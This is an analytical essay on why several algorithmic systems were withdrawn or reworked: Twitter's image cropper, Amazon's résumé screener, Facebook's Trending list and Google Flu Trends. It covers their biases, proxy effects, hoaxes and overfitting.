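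Demographic parity measures only how often each group appears, but representational harm depends on what being shown implies. Yee and colleagues imagine a photo of a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, cropped to show one of them. Leaving out the darker-skinned person is a slight if the post is about software engineers, but showing only that person is worse if the post is about criminals. A cropper could satisfy parity and still make the more harmful choice in both posts, because it has no information about the context.

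Crops that focus on jersey numbers raise a similar problem. The network may respond only to the digits, but viewers do not know that, and either way they see a woman's body without her head, a kind of image with a long history.

"Image Cropping on Twitter" concludes from this that saliency cropping itself was the mistake. The method assumes that every photo has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, and that data on where people look can identify it. But the poster may have wanted to draw attention to something else, and would have no say in the crop even if the algorithm favored each group at equal rates. Twitter adopted this reasoning in its May 2021 statement, concluding that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people".

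Public pressure explains Twitter's decision at least as well as principle does. Twitter had cropped photos for years without asking anyone, and it promised users a choice within weeks of a public scandal. Because the promise came before the study, the study's argument cannot have been the original reason for it, and Twitter's own employees were then unlikely to recommend keeping the cropper. The argument could still be right, and a company that wanted to keep the feature could have adjusted its rules and announced equal rates.

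If Twitter applied the principle consistently, it would also cover much more than cropping. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, complains that the company opened a relatively unimportant algorithm to outsiders while keeping the timeline algorithm closed. Users also have no say in how the timeline ranks their posts. Twitter could defend treating cropping and ranking differently because it can show every photo whole but can't put every post first. However, that defense depends on cropping having a good replacement, not on users having a right to decide.

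Letting users choose how their photos are cropped does not necessarily protect the people in them. A user who sets the focal point of a group photo can deliberately cut out a colleague. Showing the full image avoids this unless the user crops it before uploading.

The argument also allows for keeping the model. An app could use saliency to suggest a crop and let the user overrule it, which would answer most of the complaint about control. Yee and colleagues accept that such designs are possible, and that automatic cropping may be suitable for less sensitive content with a smaller audience.

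The argument is most convincing when a system has no correct behavior to restore. Engineers can repair a system only if they know what it would do without the fault. A photo app should never label a person a gorilla, so the correct behavior is clear even if it is hard to achieve. When two people cannot fit into one crop, no choice is correct, and equal rates would only spread the exclusions evenly. Showing the whole photo avoids the choice for most pictures and needs no model. Twitter gave up some consistency and screen space, a small loss compared with what Google would have lost by no longer labeling photos.

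### The bias bounty and what remained

Twitter removed the cropper in stages. At first, only photos of standard shape appeared uncropped, and only in the mobile timeline. The company then held a contest for outsiders to look for more faults in the system, which it was already phasing out, and gave participants the cropping code (Tech Brew, 2021). The contest ran from July 30 to August 6, 2021, according to Twitter's announcement. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, organized it with her colleague Jutta Williams.

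The winning entry showed that the model gave higher scores to faces that were slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. Other entries, summarized by The Next Web (2021), showed that it sometimes cropped out people with gray hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favored Latin script over Arabic and lighter-skinned emoji over darker ones. Correcting only the disparities in Twitter's own study would have left these biases in place.

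Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* concluded that the biases seemed to be in the core saliency model and that it had often learned them from its training data. Changing the argmax rule could therefore have reduced their effects but not removed them. The contest was cheap. Kayser-Bril counted more than 30 entries for $7,000 in prizes, about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and quoted a member of Twitter's ethics team who said finding all these biases "would have taken us a year".

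By then Twitter was working to end saliency cropping entirely. A spokesperson told the technology site ZDNet that the company had mostly eliminated it, according to a copy of the report posted on Hi-Network.

X has since moved further toward showing whole pictures. Posts with several photos used to appear as a grid of small thumbnails. During 2026 X began replacing the grid with a row that users swipe sideways, according to *Twitter Carousel* (Altug, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells posting tools. In Altug's test post, the first image appeared in full, with the edge of the next visible beside it. *X expands access to video creation features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in November X made these posts available to all users, with up to 20 images or videos each, and that people can edit photos before posting. Whether X still uses a saliency model for any thumbnails is unconfirmed.

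## Amazon's résumé-screening tool

Amazon began building a résumé-screening tool in 2014 and had abandoned it by early 2017, without telling the public that it existed. Almost everything known about the project comes from one Reuters story, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018).

### What Reuters reported

Amazon was about to hire heavily. Its workforce more than tripled between June 2015 and the time of the story, to 575,700. A team at its Edinburgh engineering hub, eventually about a dozen people, set out to build software that would search the web for promising candidates. The tool rated people from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. According to one source, the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the best five and hire those people.

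The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. These résumés covered ten years, and most came from men. The models learned to give little weight to skills common among applicants, such as writing code. They favored verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

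By 2015 Amazon had realized that the tool's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", for instance in the name of a chess club, and to graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. By the start of 2017 the company had disbanded the team.

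This evidence has serious limits. Dastin relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project, and some details, including the verbs, come from only one of them. Unlike Twitter's cropper, Amazon's tool has had no published audit, so the size of the penalty and the number of models that applied it are unknown. The models may have learned which applicants Amazon had hired, or only what its past applicants' résumés looked like.

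Accounts of how recruiters used the tool also differ. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true, depending on what counts as evaluating someone. It is unknown whether any woman missed an interview because of the tool.

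### Why deleting a word is not enough

An invented example shows why Amazon's edits might have failed. An employer has records of 200 equally qualified past applicants, 100 women and 100 men. Its recruiters interviewed 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The employer trains a model to use the words on a résumé to predict how likely the recruiters were to interview the applicant.

The model never receives anyone's sex, but the word "women's" appears on every woman's résumé and on no man's. Softball appears on the résumés of 80 women and 20 men, and it made no difference to the recruiters.

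1. The employer trains the model on both words. Résumés with "women's" score 40 and the others score 60. Softball has no effect, because it adds nothing to what "women's" already reveals.
2. Engineers delete "women's" from the data and train the model again. Of the 100 applicants who mentioned softball, recruiters had interviewed 32 women and 12 men, so softball résumés now score 44. Of the other 100, they had interviewed 8 women and 48 men, so those résumés score 56.
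3. The average score is now 46.4 for women (0.8 × 44 + 0.2 × 56) and 53.6 for men. The gap was 20 points before the deletion and is 7.2 points after it.

More than a third of the gap remains because softball, a hobby the recruiters never cared about, has become a proxy. The number of rooms became a proxy for floor area in the same way in the apartment example.

The size of the remaining gap depends on how well the remaining words reveal an applicant's sex. In the example, someone who mentions softball has an 80% chance of being a woman, and someone who does not has a 20% chance. This chance averages 0.68 among the women and 0.32 among the men, and

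$$20 \times (0.68 - 0.32) = 7.2$$

The gap would disappear, with both averages at 0.5, if the remaining words revealed nothing about an applicant's sex, and it would return in full if they revealed it completely. The formula assumes that the old bias depended only on sex and that the model fits the old decisions accurately. Balancing the data would not help, because the example already has as many women as men and the bias is in the decisions that the model learned to copy.

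Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. They matched men and women with similar skills, degrees and experience, and trained classifiers to predict each applicant's sex. Even after they removed names, email addresses, hobbies and words such as "womens" and "waitress", the best classifier, given one résumé from a woman and one from a man, could tell which was which about 82% of the time. The remaining clues included "ballet" and "wellesley", the name of a women's college. Some adverbs were also clues, with "collaboratively" associated with women and "aggressively" with men.

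Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the most revealing terms, up to 40,000 of them, and checked how well a résumé screener still predicted which applicants got a callback. The screener worked as well as before until the classifier's success rate fell to about 70%. By the time the classifier did little better than guessing, the screener was useless. These results may be optimistic, because they did not retrain the classifier after each round of deletions. A retrained classifier might have used new clues, as the model in the example used softball.

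De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) observed such a shift directly in *Bias in Bios*. They trained models to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies, with and without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". A neural network trained without these clues gave more weight to the word "women". Removing the clues still narrowed the gender gaps in the models' success rates, with almost no loss of overall accuracy, so Amazon's edits probably also helped. But so many words correlate with gender that the researchers did not consider it feasible to delete them all.

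### What an employer can fix

The employer in the example can find the remaining gap by comparing the average scores of women and men, without knowing anything about softball. It can also close the gap, for instance by adding 7.2 points to every woman's score, which brings both averages to 53.6.

This would not remove the proxy, though. The model would still deduct 12 points for softball, so a woman who plays it would score 51.2 and an equally qualified woman who does not would score 63.2. Deleting softball as well would solve the problem in this example, because the model would have no words left to use. A real résumé has hundreds of other words, many of which correlate with both sex and skill.

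An employer can therefore measure and reduce the gap between groups it knows about, but it cannot prove that no undiscovered proxy remains. It also has to keep measuring, because next year's applicants may use different words. But the lack of a guarantee is a weak reason to abandon a tool if the alternative is the recruiters whose decisions it learned from, who produced a gap of 20 points in the example.

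### Why Amazon gave up

Amazon declined to discuss the tool's technical problems, so the reasons for ending it also come from the anonymous sources. They said executives had lost hope for the project and that, besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random.

Retellings tend to leave this out. In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, for example, Goodman blames bias alone. She argues that software that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

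Poor results seem to be the best explanation for the withdrawal. A tool that cannot identify qualified people is not worth keeping, even if it treats men and women alike. Bias also seems not to have been decisive, since Amazon noticed it in 2015 and apparently kept the team going for about another year. Near-random ratings are compatible with the reported bias, because a model can fail to identify qualified people and still deduct points for a particular word.

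Executives did lose confidence in the tool, but its poor results alone would have been enough to cause that. There is much less evidence that Amazon was unable to correct the bias. Its engineers neutralized the terms they knew about, and no source described a failed attempt to close a measured gap between men and women. Amazon could also give up the tool easily, because human recruiters had been doing the job all along.

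### The return of automated screening

Like some other withdrawn systems, Amazon's came back in new forms. One of Dastin's sources said the company still used a "much-watered down version" for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

In 2022 the news site Recode reported on a leaked internal Amazon paper about a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Amazon's Sexist Hiring Bot is Back with a Twist*, Amazon trained the system on current employees' performance reviews, résumés and pre-hire assessments, and used it to predict which applicants would do well. It had reportedly already helped fill jobs in software development and technical program management. The magazine treats it as a revival of the old tool, but offers no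 evidence that the two share any models.

Performance reviews are closer to what an employer wants to know than recruiters' past choices are. But managers can be biased too, and reviews exist only for people Amazon hired. The internal paper described the system's precision as "comparable to that of the manual process". That is much better than the results Dastin's sources described, but it does not show whether the system treats women fairly.

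Amazon has since confirmed, in an undated account of its hiring tools, that for some roles machine learning moves applicants forward before a recruiter reviews their résumés. Recruiters review everyone else, so the model cannot reject an application by itself. A model biased toward men would still move them forward sooner. Amazon says it monitors outcomes by gender and race, which is how an employer would catch the softball gap, but it gives no figures.

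On a later page, Amazon reports that applicants who reach an interview are 24% more likely to do well in the first round if its matching technology assessed them. This suggests the technology is useful, though a stricter filter could produce the same result by letting fewer people through.

Amazon also sells automated hiring to other companies. Its cloud division, AWS, announced a preview of one such product on April 28, 2026, in *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026). AI agents interview candidates by voice at any hour and score their answers, and recruiters make the final decision. The product is for high-volume hiring in places such as shops and warehouses. GeekWire reports that it hides names and résumés from recruiters, who see anonymized scores and transcripts. However, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs*, recruiters can also play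 the recordings, and a voice often reveals a person's sex. A transcript can also contain clues to a person's sex, such as a mention of softball.

Other large employers mostly buy such tools from specialist companies. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies used algorithms from one of them, HireVue, as of May 2023. The figure comes from a Stanford-led study of Pymetrics, a rival that screens applicants with online games. According to eWeek's *Stanford Study*, the researchers examined 4 million applications to 156 employers. In about one in 10 positions, they found that Black applicants were selected at a substantially lower rate, which is legally termed adverse impact. The researchers also warned that if a dominant vendor's tool were found to discriminate, thousands of employers could face disruption at once. Amazon's tool was an internal experiment, so dropping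 it caused no such disruption.

In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The claims have not been proven.

### A current audit

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) mentions the Workday ruling as a reason for testing 14 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to invite an applicant to a phone interview. The applicants came in pairs with identical education and work history, and only their names differed. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for the race comparison, and 13 of the models judged 48,048 pairs for the gender comparison. The table shows four of the models, from oldest to newest.

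| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points in favor of White applicants | 1.92 points in favor of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 points in favor of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points in favor of Black applicants | 2.12 points in favor of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that clearly favored White applicants or men. Most later models leaned the other way. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected the old bias when they tried to make models behave better. This is plausible, but the test included only one model from 2023 and did not isolate the cause. GPT-5.4-mini at least shows that a model can have almost no measurable gap on a test like this.

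The audit varied only the names, so it could not detect proxies such as softball. It also tested the models with a simple instruction, not the products employers buy, which may add their own rules and data.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also varied the wording of the résumés. They asked five older language models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés in male and female versions, with the same work history, education and skills. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%. In a follow-up on 300 of the résumés, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap wherever their effect was detectable, and the wording accounted for the rest. Hiding applicants' names would therefore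 have left much of this gap in place, though the wording's share may be smaller on real résumés because the researchers deliberately chose stereotyped words.

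## Facebook's Trending module

In August 2016, Facebook removed the team that corrected Trending, its list of popular news topics, but kept the software running. Amazon instead kept its recruiters and dropped its résumé tool. Facebook shut down the rest of Trending in June 2018.

### How Trending worked

Facebook launched its Trending list in January 2014. It appeared in a box in the upper right corner of the website, and on phones it appeared after the user tapped the search bar. It was separate from the News Feed, the main stream of posts.

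Facebook (2016) described how Trending found topics in a letter to Senator John Thune, chair of the Senate's commerce committee. Software predicted the topic of each post, looked for topics that many more people were posting about than a short time before, and put those topics in a queue. From mid-2014 it also scanned headlines from news sites. BuzzFeed News' *Here's Why Facebook's Trending Algorithm Keeps Promoting Fake News* describes the algorithm as trained on users' likes, shares and clicks, so Trending relied at least partly on machine learning.

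From July 2014, contractors hired through the consulting firm Accenture reviewed the queue. They had several jobs:

1. They confirmed that the topic was a current event. People post "#lunch" every day around noon, but it is not news.
2. They corrected the name if necessary, for instance from "Thoroughbred Horse Racing" to "Kentucky Derby".
3. They wrote a short description, using facts that at least three outlets on a list of more than a thousand had reported.
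4. They chose a category, such as sports or science.
5. They checked ten major news outlets. A topic that led the coverage at five of them got a slight boost, and one that led at all ten got a larger boost.

A second algorithm then personalized the list for each user.

Osofsky wrote for Facebook in *Information About Trending Topics* that the contractors rejected about 40% of the queue as noise; the figure in the letter to Thune was up to half. Besides filtering the output, the contractors could rename and promote topics. A Facebook tool called Signal showed the topics before and after review. The Washington Post called the unreviewed list "an indecipherable sea of place names, sports teams and conspiracies".

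### The bias allegations

On May 9, 2016, the technology site Gizmodo published claims by former contractors that their colleagues had routinely kept conservative news off the Trending list. Thune wrote to Facebook the next day. *Facebook Shares Trending Guidelines, Amid Reports of Bias* (Maisto, 2016) reports that Facebook published its review guidelines on May 12, a few hours after they had leaked to The Guardian.

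In its May 23 reply to Thune, Facebook said it had found no evidence of systematic bias. The company had analyzed more than 3,000 decisions from the previous 90 days and found that reviewers accepted, boosted and set aside liberal and conservative topics at virtually identical rates. It also examined more than 600 decisions on subjects the press had named. For example, reviewers had accepted Ted Cruz as a topic more than 160 times.

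Facebook conducted this inquiry itself. The accusers were former workers, so the 90 days may not have covered their time on the team, and Facebook could not reconstruct reliable logs from before December 2014. Equal acceptance rates also do not rule out bias, because fair reviewers would have accepted a higher share of the conservative topics if a higher share of them concerned real events. Facebook did find one rule that could have unintentionally disadvantaged some topics. Until July 2015, reviewers could accept a topic only if its first 12 posts included one from a news organization, a primary source or a verified page.

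Facebook promised Thune more training and oversight for the reviewers. It also promised to stop using its lists of news outlets, so reviewers would no longer check topics against established newsrooms' coverage.

### Facebook removes the editors

Three months later, Facebook went much further and announced in *Search FYI* (2016), a post dated August 26, that people would no longer write descriptions for Trending. Some reports give the wrong date. Law Street Media's *Facebook Has Trended Fake Articles Since Getting Rid of Human Editors* places the change in September, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook's news algorithm promotes 9/11 'truther' article* dates the announcement to August 27.

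Facebook said it wanted to offer Trending to more people around the world, which would be hard if staff had to summarize every topic by hand. It said it had always hoped to automate this work, but was doing so sooner because of feedback it had received that year. The change would also leave its team with fewer individual decisions to make. Facebook had found no systematic bias, but it responded to the accusation by reducing the role of human judgment.

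On the same day, Facebook laid off the 15 to 18 contractors who made up the editorial staff, Quartz reported in *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news*. Engineers took over the review. According to Quartz, Facebook maintained that the editors had only written descriptions, but its letter to Thune had described a much larger role for them.

People still approved topics under the new system, but by a much lower standard. The Washington Post reported that the engineers had to accept any topic with at least three recent articles from any source, or with one recent article and five related posts. BuzzFeed News found that the guidelines also required them to check headlines for hoaxes and "demonstrably false information", though they evidently missed some.

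### False stories on the list

By Sunday, August 28, the name of Megyn Kelly, then a Fox News anchor, was on the list. The attached headline called her a traitor and claimed that Fox had thrown her out for backing Hillary Clinton. Fox had not fired her. Gadgets 360's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, reports that her name stayed on the list until about 9:30 a.m. Eastern time on Monday.

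The Washington Times (2016) reported that Facebook had approved the article automatically, but it also quoted Justin Osofsky, a Facebook vice president, as saying that the review team had accepted the topic "thinking it was a real-world topic". Both accounts can be partly right, since software chose the article and people accepted the topic. The hoax therefore got past human reviewers, who were not the editors Facebook had just dismissed.

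The Washington Post then logged every news story that trended on four Facebook accounts during working hours from August 31 to September 22. *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, reprinted in the Daily Herald, reports that five stories were indisputably fake and three were profoundly inaccurate, or about one every two working days. One story, from a satirical site, described magical features of the new iPhone. Another was a tabloid article claiming that the September 11 attacks were a controlled demolition. Facebook removed that topic by hand, which a spokesman called a "temporary step".

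The Post probably missed some hoaxes, because Facebook personalized the lists and nobody was checking them at night or on weekends. The article does not give the total number of stories logged, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. There is also no matching count from before August 26 to show how much worse the list had become. But the old requirement for three listed outlets would probably have stopped most of these stories, and a former team member told the Post that the result was "beyond predictable".

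Other mistakes were easier to trace to the missing editors. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Trending News Is A Total Mess* reported that Beyoncé appeared in the politics section because of a performance at an awards show. The contractors' work had included choosing the category.

### Why popularity is not enough

To see which of these faults better software could have repaired, suppose the software scores each topic by dividing the number of posts about it in the past hour by the hourly average over the previous day.

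| Topic | Posts in the past hour | Earlier hourly average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| #lunch, at noon | 60,000 | 6,000 | 10 |
| True report that an anchor has lost her job | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| False report that an anchor has lost her job | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Protests in their second week | 200,000 | 190,000 | 1.05 |

The protests are the biggest story but get the lowest score. Facebook's algorithm once had this fault. It missed topics that people discussed heavily for a long time, so reviewers added "Ferguson" by hand after the police shooting of Michael Brown. Engineers can correct this by also counting total posts. They can remove #lunch by comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days, which lowers its score to about 1. Facebook made broadly similar adjustments and told Thune that they had dramatically reduced the need for manual corrections.

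The true and false reports, however, have identical numbers, so no formula that uses only these numbers can separate them. A surge of posts shows that people are interested in a claim, and they can be just as interested in a false one.

False stories may even be more likely to become popular. BuzzFeed News analyzed more than 1,000 posts from highly partisan Facebook pages and found that false or misleading posts that supported readers' existing beliefs drew more engagement than accurate ones. If 2% of stories are false, and a false story is three times as likely to surge as a true one, about 6% of the surging stories will be false.

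Software can use other evidence, such as who is sharing a story. Kate Starbird, who studied online rumors at the University of Washington, told BuzzFeed News that the algorithm should look for stories that seem valid to a large and diverse group of people. Kalina Bontcheva, who led a European project on detecting rumors, expected such systems to eventually score the reliability of users and websites. But she warned that an algorithm that could remove hoaxes would face the same accusations of bias as the editors had. Facebook would still need to decide which sources to trust, and that decision had led to the accusations in May.

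### The 2017 redesign

Facebook adopted part of this approach in January 2017. Cathcart (2017) explains in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* that a single popular post or article could previously push a topic onto the list. The new system considered how many publishers were posting articles about the topic and how much engagement those articles received as a group. Each topic now came with a publisher's headline, and everyone in a region saw the same topics. Cathcart thought the update might help keep out hoaxes. By April 21 it had reached all five countries where Trending was available: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and India.

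Counting publishers helps only if they check stories independently. Suppose each of three websites would publish a particular false story one time in ten. All three will publish it one time in 1,000 if they decide independently, but one time in ten if two of them copy the first. The Kelly article had spread by copying. The version on Facebook's list quoted a blog post, which had taken the story from a third site. The old list of outlets had offered some protection against this, but the redesigned module had no list of approved publishers.

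It is unclear how well the redesign worked, because no count like the Post's seems to exist for 2017 or 2018. Facebook was still investing in the feature in May 2017. In *Update on Trending*, Ahmadi and Angelo (2017) introduced a new results page and reported that users often had trouble finding Trending in the mobile app. Facebook planned to test showing the top three topics in some people's News Feeds.

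### Low use or an unfixable fault?

On June 1, 2018, Facebook announced that it would remove Trending the following week. In *Removing Trending From Facebook*, Hardiman gave three reasons: the module was available in only five countries, it accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers on average, and the company's research showed that people found it less and less useful. Facebook also ended the products and outside services that relied on Trending's data. The announcement included no plan to bring the module back.

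CJR's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) notes the years of controversy over the module and says that low interest was probably not the only reason Facebook removed it. The Associated Press' *Facebook Kills ‘Trending’ Topics, Tests Breaking News Label* (2018) mentions the module's trouble with fake news, political balance and the limits of AI.

The timing supports Facebook's explanation. The worst publicity came in the autumn of 2016, but Facebook kept the module for 21 months after dismissing the editors. During that time it redesigned Trending and tried to make it easier to find. The module's position can also explain its low use, even if the algorithm had no faults, because people were moving to phones, where Trending was hidden behind the search bar.

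But the fault may have contributed to the reasons Facebook gave. Facebook had planned to take Trending to many more countries, and may have held back because the list was unreliable. Limited availability may then have lowered the share of clicks. If the 1.5% was a share of clicks worldwide, and a third of all clicks came from the five countries, the share within them could have been as high as 4.5%. People may also have found Trending less useful because its written descriptions had been removed and hoaxes had appeared in it. Figures for usefulness before and after August 2016 would help to settle the question, but Facebook gave none.

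Facebook already had a workable way to keep most hoaxes out of Trending, and had employed fewer than 20 people to do it, so the claim that Trending could not be fixed also needs qualification. Rehiring them would have cost a company of Facebook's size very little, although a worldwide service in many languages would have needed far more people. But Facebook had no way to tell true stories from false ones without visibly exercising editorial judgment. Poynter (2016) observed in late October that accusations of bias had led to the hasty removal of the whole team, while Facebook had announced no substantive steps against the hoaxes that followed. The company seems to have considered accusations of bias a greater danger than hoaxes.

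Low use is therefore the best-supported reason Facebook finally withdrew the module. The unreliable list probably contributed, but the public evidence cannot show how much. The political controversy is much more clearly the reason Facebook dismissed the editors, since the company said the feedback had led it to make the change sooner.

### What came after Trending

The replacements Hardiman announced relied less on surges in popularity. Facebook was letting 80 publishers mark their own posts as breaking news. It was also testing a section called Today In, with news from local publishers and officials, and planned a section for news programs in Watch, its video service. In each case, Facebook got its news from sources it had identified in advance, although it had moved away from using lists of sources in 2016.

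A larger replacement, a tab called Facebook News, followed in 2019. People chose its top stories at first, but Meta, Facebook's parent company, later handed the job entirely to algorithms, according to TechSpot's *Facebook to remove the News tab in US and Australia*. Meta closed the tab in the United Kingdom, France and Germany in 2023, and announced in *An Update on Facebook News* (2024) that it would do the same in the United States and Australia in early April 2024. The company said that the number of people using the tab in those two countries had fallen by more than 80% in the previous year, and that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds.

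This partly supports the low-use explanation for Trending, since a news product designed differently also lost its audience. But AP News' *Facebook News tab will soon be unavailable as Meta scales back news* notes that Meta was by then reducing news and political content across its platforms after years of criticism. Meta may have caused part of the decline it gave as its reason for removing the tab.

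Trending topics had meanwhile returned on Threads, Meta's rival to X, with a US launch in February 2024 reported in 9to5Mac's *Threads begins rolling out Trending feature to users in the US*. Instagram's *Introducing Trending Now on Threads* explains that machine learning selects up to five topics from what people are posting about and engaging with. Specialists then review the topics and their search results for violations of Meta's content rules, but do not curate the list. By 2026 Meta had extended the feature to Japan, Vietnam, Taiwan and Brazil, and Social Media Today reports that AI writes the topic summaries. Nobody seems to have counted false stories on Threads as the Post did on Facebook, so it is unclear whether Meta has become better at keeping them out.

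## Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated flu activity from web searches between November 2008 and August 2015. Outside researchers could measure its errors against figures the US government published, and could test repairs, even though Google kept the model's search terms secret. This makes it easier to judge than Facebook's Trending list, because nobody kept an official count of the false stories there and outsiders could only sample them.

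The government figure comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency. Doctors and clinics report the share of patient visits for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever of at least 100°F with a cough or sore throat. The CDC takes one to two weeks to collect and publish these reports. Google wanted to estimate the same percentage with a delay of about a day, and eventually did so for 29 countries.

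### How the model worked

Google's engineers started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and looked for those that had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures.

1. They calculated each query's share of all searches, week by week, in nine regions.
2. They tested how well each query, on its own, predicted the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. The CDC's figures covered 128 weeks in each region, or 1,152 data points in all.
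3. They ranked the queries by how closely they matched and added together the shares of the top 45, the number that gave the best fit on data they had held back.
4. They fitted one equation to turn this combined share into an estimate of doctor visits.

Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, a paper written with members of Google's Flu Trends team, give the equation in essentially this form:

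$$\operatorname{logit}(I_t) = \beta + \alpha \operatorname{logit}(Q_t) + \varepsilon_t \qquad \text{where} \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $I_t$ is the share of visits for flu-like illness in week $t$, $Q_t$ is the combined share of the chosen queries, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The logit, or log-odds, keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. Once the engineers had chosen the queries, they had only two numbers left to fit, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and both shares are small, doubling the number of flu searches roughly doubles the estimate, whatever the reason for the searches.

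The model did well at first. Its estimates for 42 later weeks, which the engineers had not used to fit the model, had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Why the matching overfits

A model overfits when it learns coincidences in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. With 50 million candidate queries and so few data points, some queries will match the flu data by luck.

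If the CDC's figures for a region had been 128 unrelated random numbers, the best of 50 million random series would typically correlate with them at about 0.46. Real flu rates are easier to match by chance, because flu rates and searches both change gradually and the data covered only a few winters. If the 128 weeks contained only as much information as 20 unrelated ones, the best random series would reach about 0.9. Google made such matches less likely by requiring a query to fit all nine regions, but flu seasons in different regions largely coincide.

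Seasonal coincidences are harder to rule out. The basketball season overlaps with the flu season, so searches for "high school basketball" ranked among the top 100 queries, although they were not among the 45 that Google used. Testing on held-back data does not expose such a query, because the two seasons overlap again the following winter.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), written by staff at Google and the CDC, cites good results on a held-back season as a sign that the model was not overfitted. But that season was another ordinary winter. Testing whether the model tracked flu or just winter required an outbreak at a different time of year.

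### The missed pandemic and the 2009 update

During the H1N1 (swine flu) pandemic, the correlation between the Google Flu Trends model and the CDC's figures fell to 0.29 between late March and early August 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) calculated the amount of flu-like illness above the level expected for the season and found that the model had picked up only about 3% of this excess nationally.

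The choice of queries seems to explain much of the failure. Searches about flu complications, such as bronchitis and the misspelled "pnumonia", made up 48% of the original model's search volume, and people made fewer of them than expected during the pandemic. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the CDC's figures closely, but searches about flu symptoms made up only 8% of the volume.

Google launched an updated model on September 24, 2009. It used about 160 queries instead of about 40, and searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of the volume. Cook and colleagues report that the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.945 with the CDC's figures for the first wave of the pandemic. But Google had trained the model on data from that wave, so the correlation shows only that the model could describe the wave after the fact.

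Olson and colleagues found that the updated model's estimates accounted for 94% of the variation in the national figures during the training period, but only 73% in live use from then until March 2013.

Cook and colleagues had said Google would keep updating the model every year, but it did not. In *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of what went wrong, Copeland, Romano and colleagues explain that the company evaluated the model after every season but left it unchanged because it was performing well.

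### Two years of high estimates

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) reported in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that Flu Trends' estimates were higher than the CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 21, 2011, to September 1, 2013. The error became famous in the winter of 2012–13, when the estimate reached more than double the official figure. After the season, Copeland and colleagues published the following comparison with two alternatives.

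| Week beginning | CDC figure | Flu Trends | Same model, retrained on 2003–2012 | Elastic Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 23 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| December 30 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| January 6 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| January 13 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| January 20 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

In its worst week, Flu Trends was 6.04 percentage points too high. Retraining the old model, a routine update that Google had skipped, would have reduced this error by 39%. Elastic Net, a kind of regression that gives each query its own weight and sets most of the weights to zero, would have reduced it by 78%. Google knew how the season had gone when it chose which alternatives to present, so these figures may overstate how much the alternatives would have helped.

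Google said that heavy news coverage of a severe flu season had made healthy people search for flu, and that the model had counted their searches as signs of illness. Google had software to remove sudden spikes in searches, but had designed it for spikes of three to seven days, the usual effect of a news story, and the 2012–13 surge lasted all season. Duclos (2019), in *Algorithmic futures*, adds that journalists reported Flu Trends' own alarming estimates, which probably led to more searches by worried people and still higher estimates.

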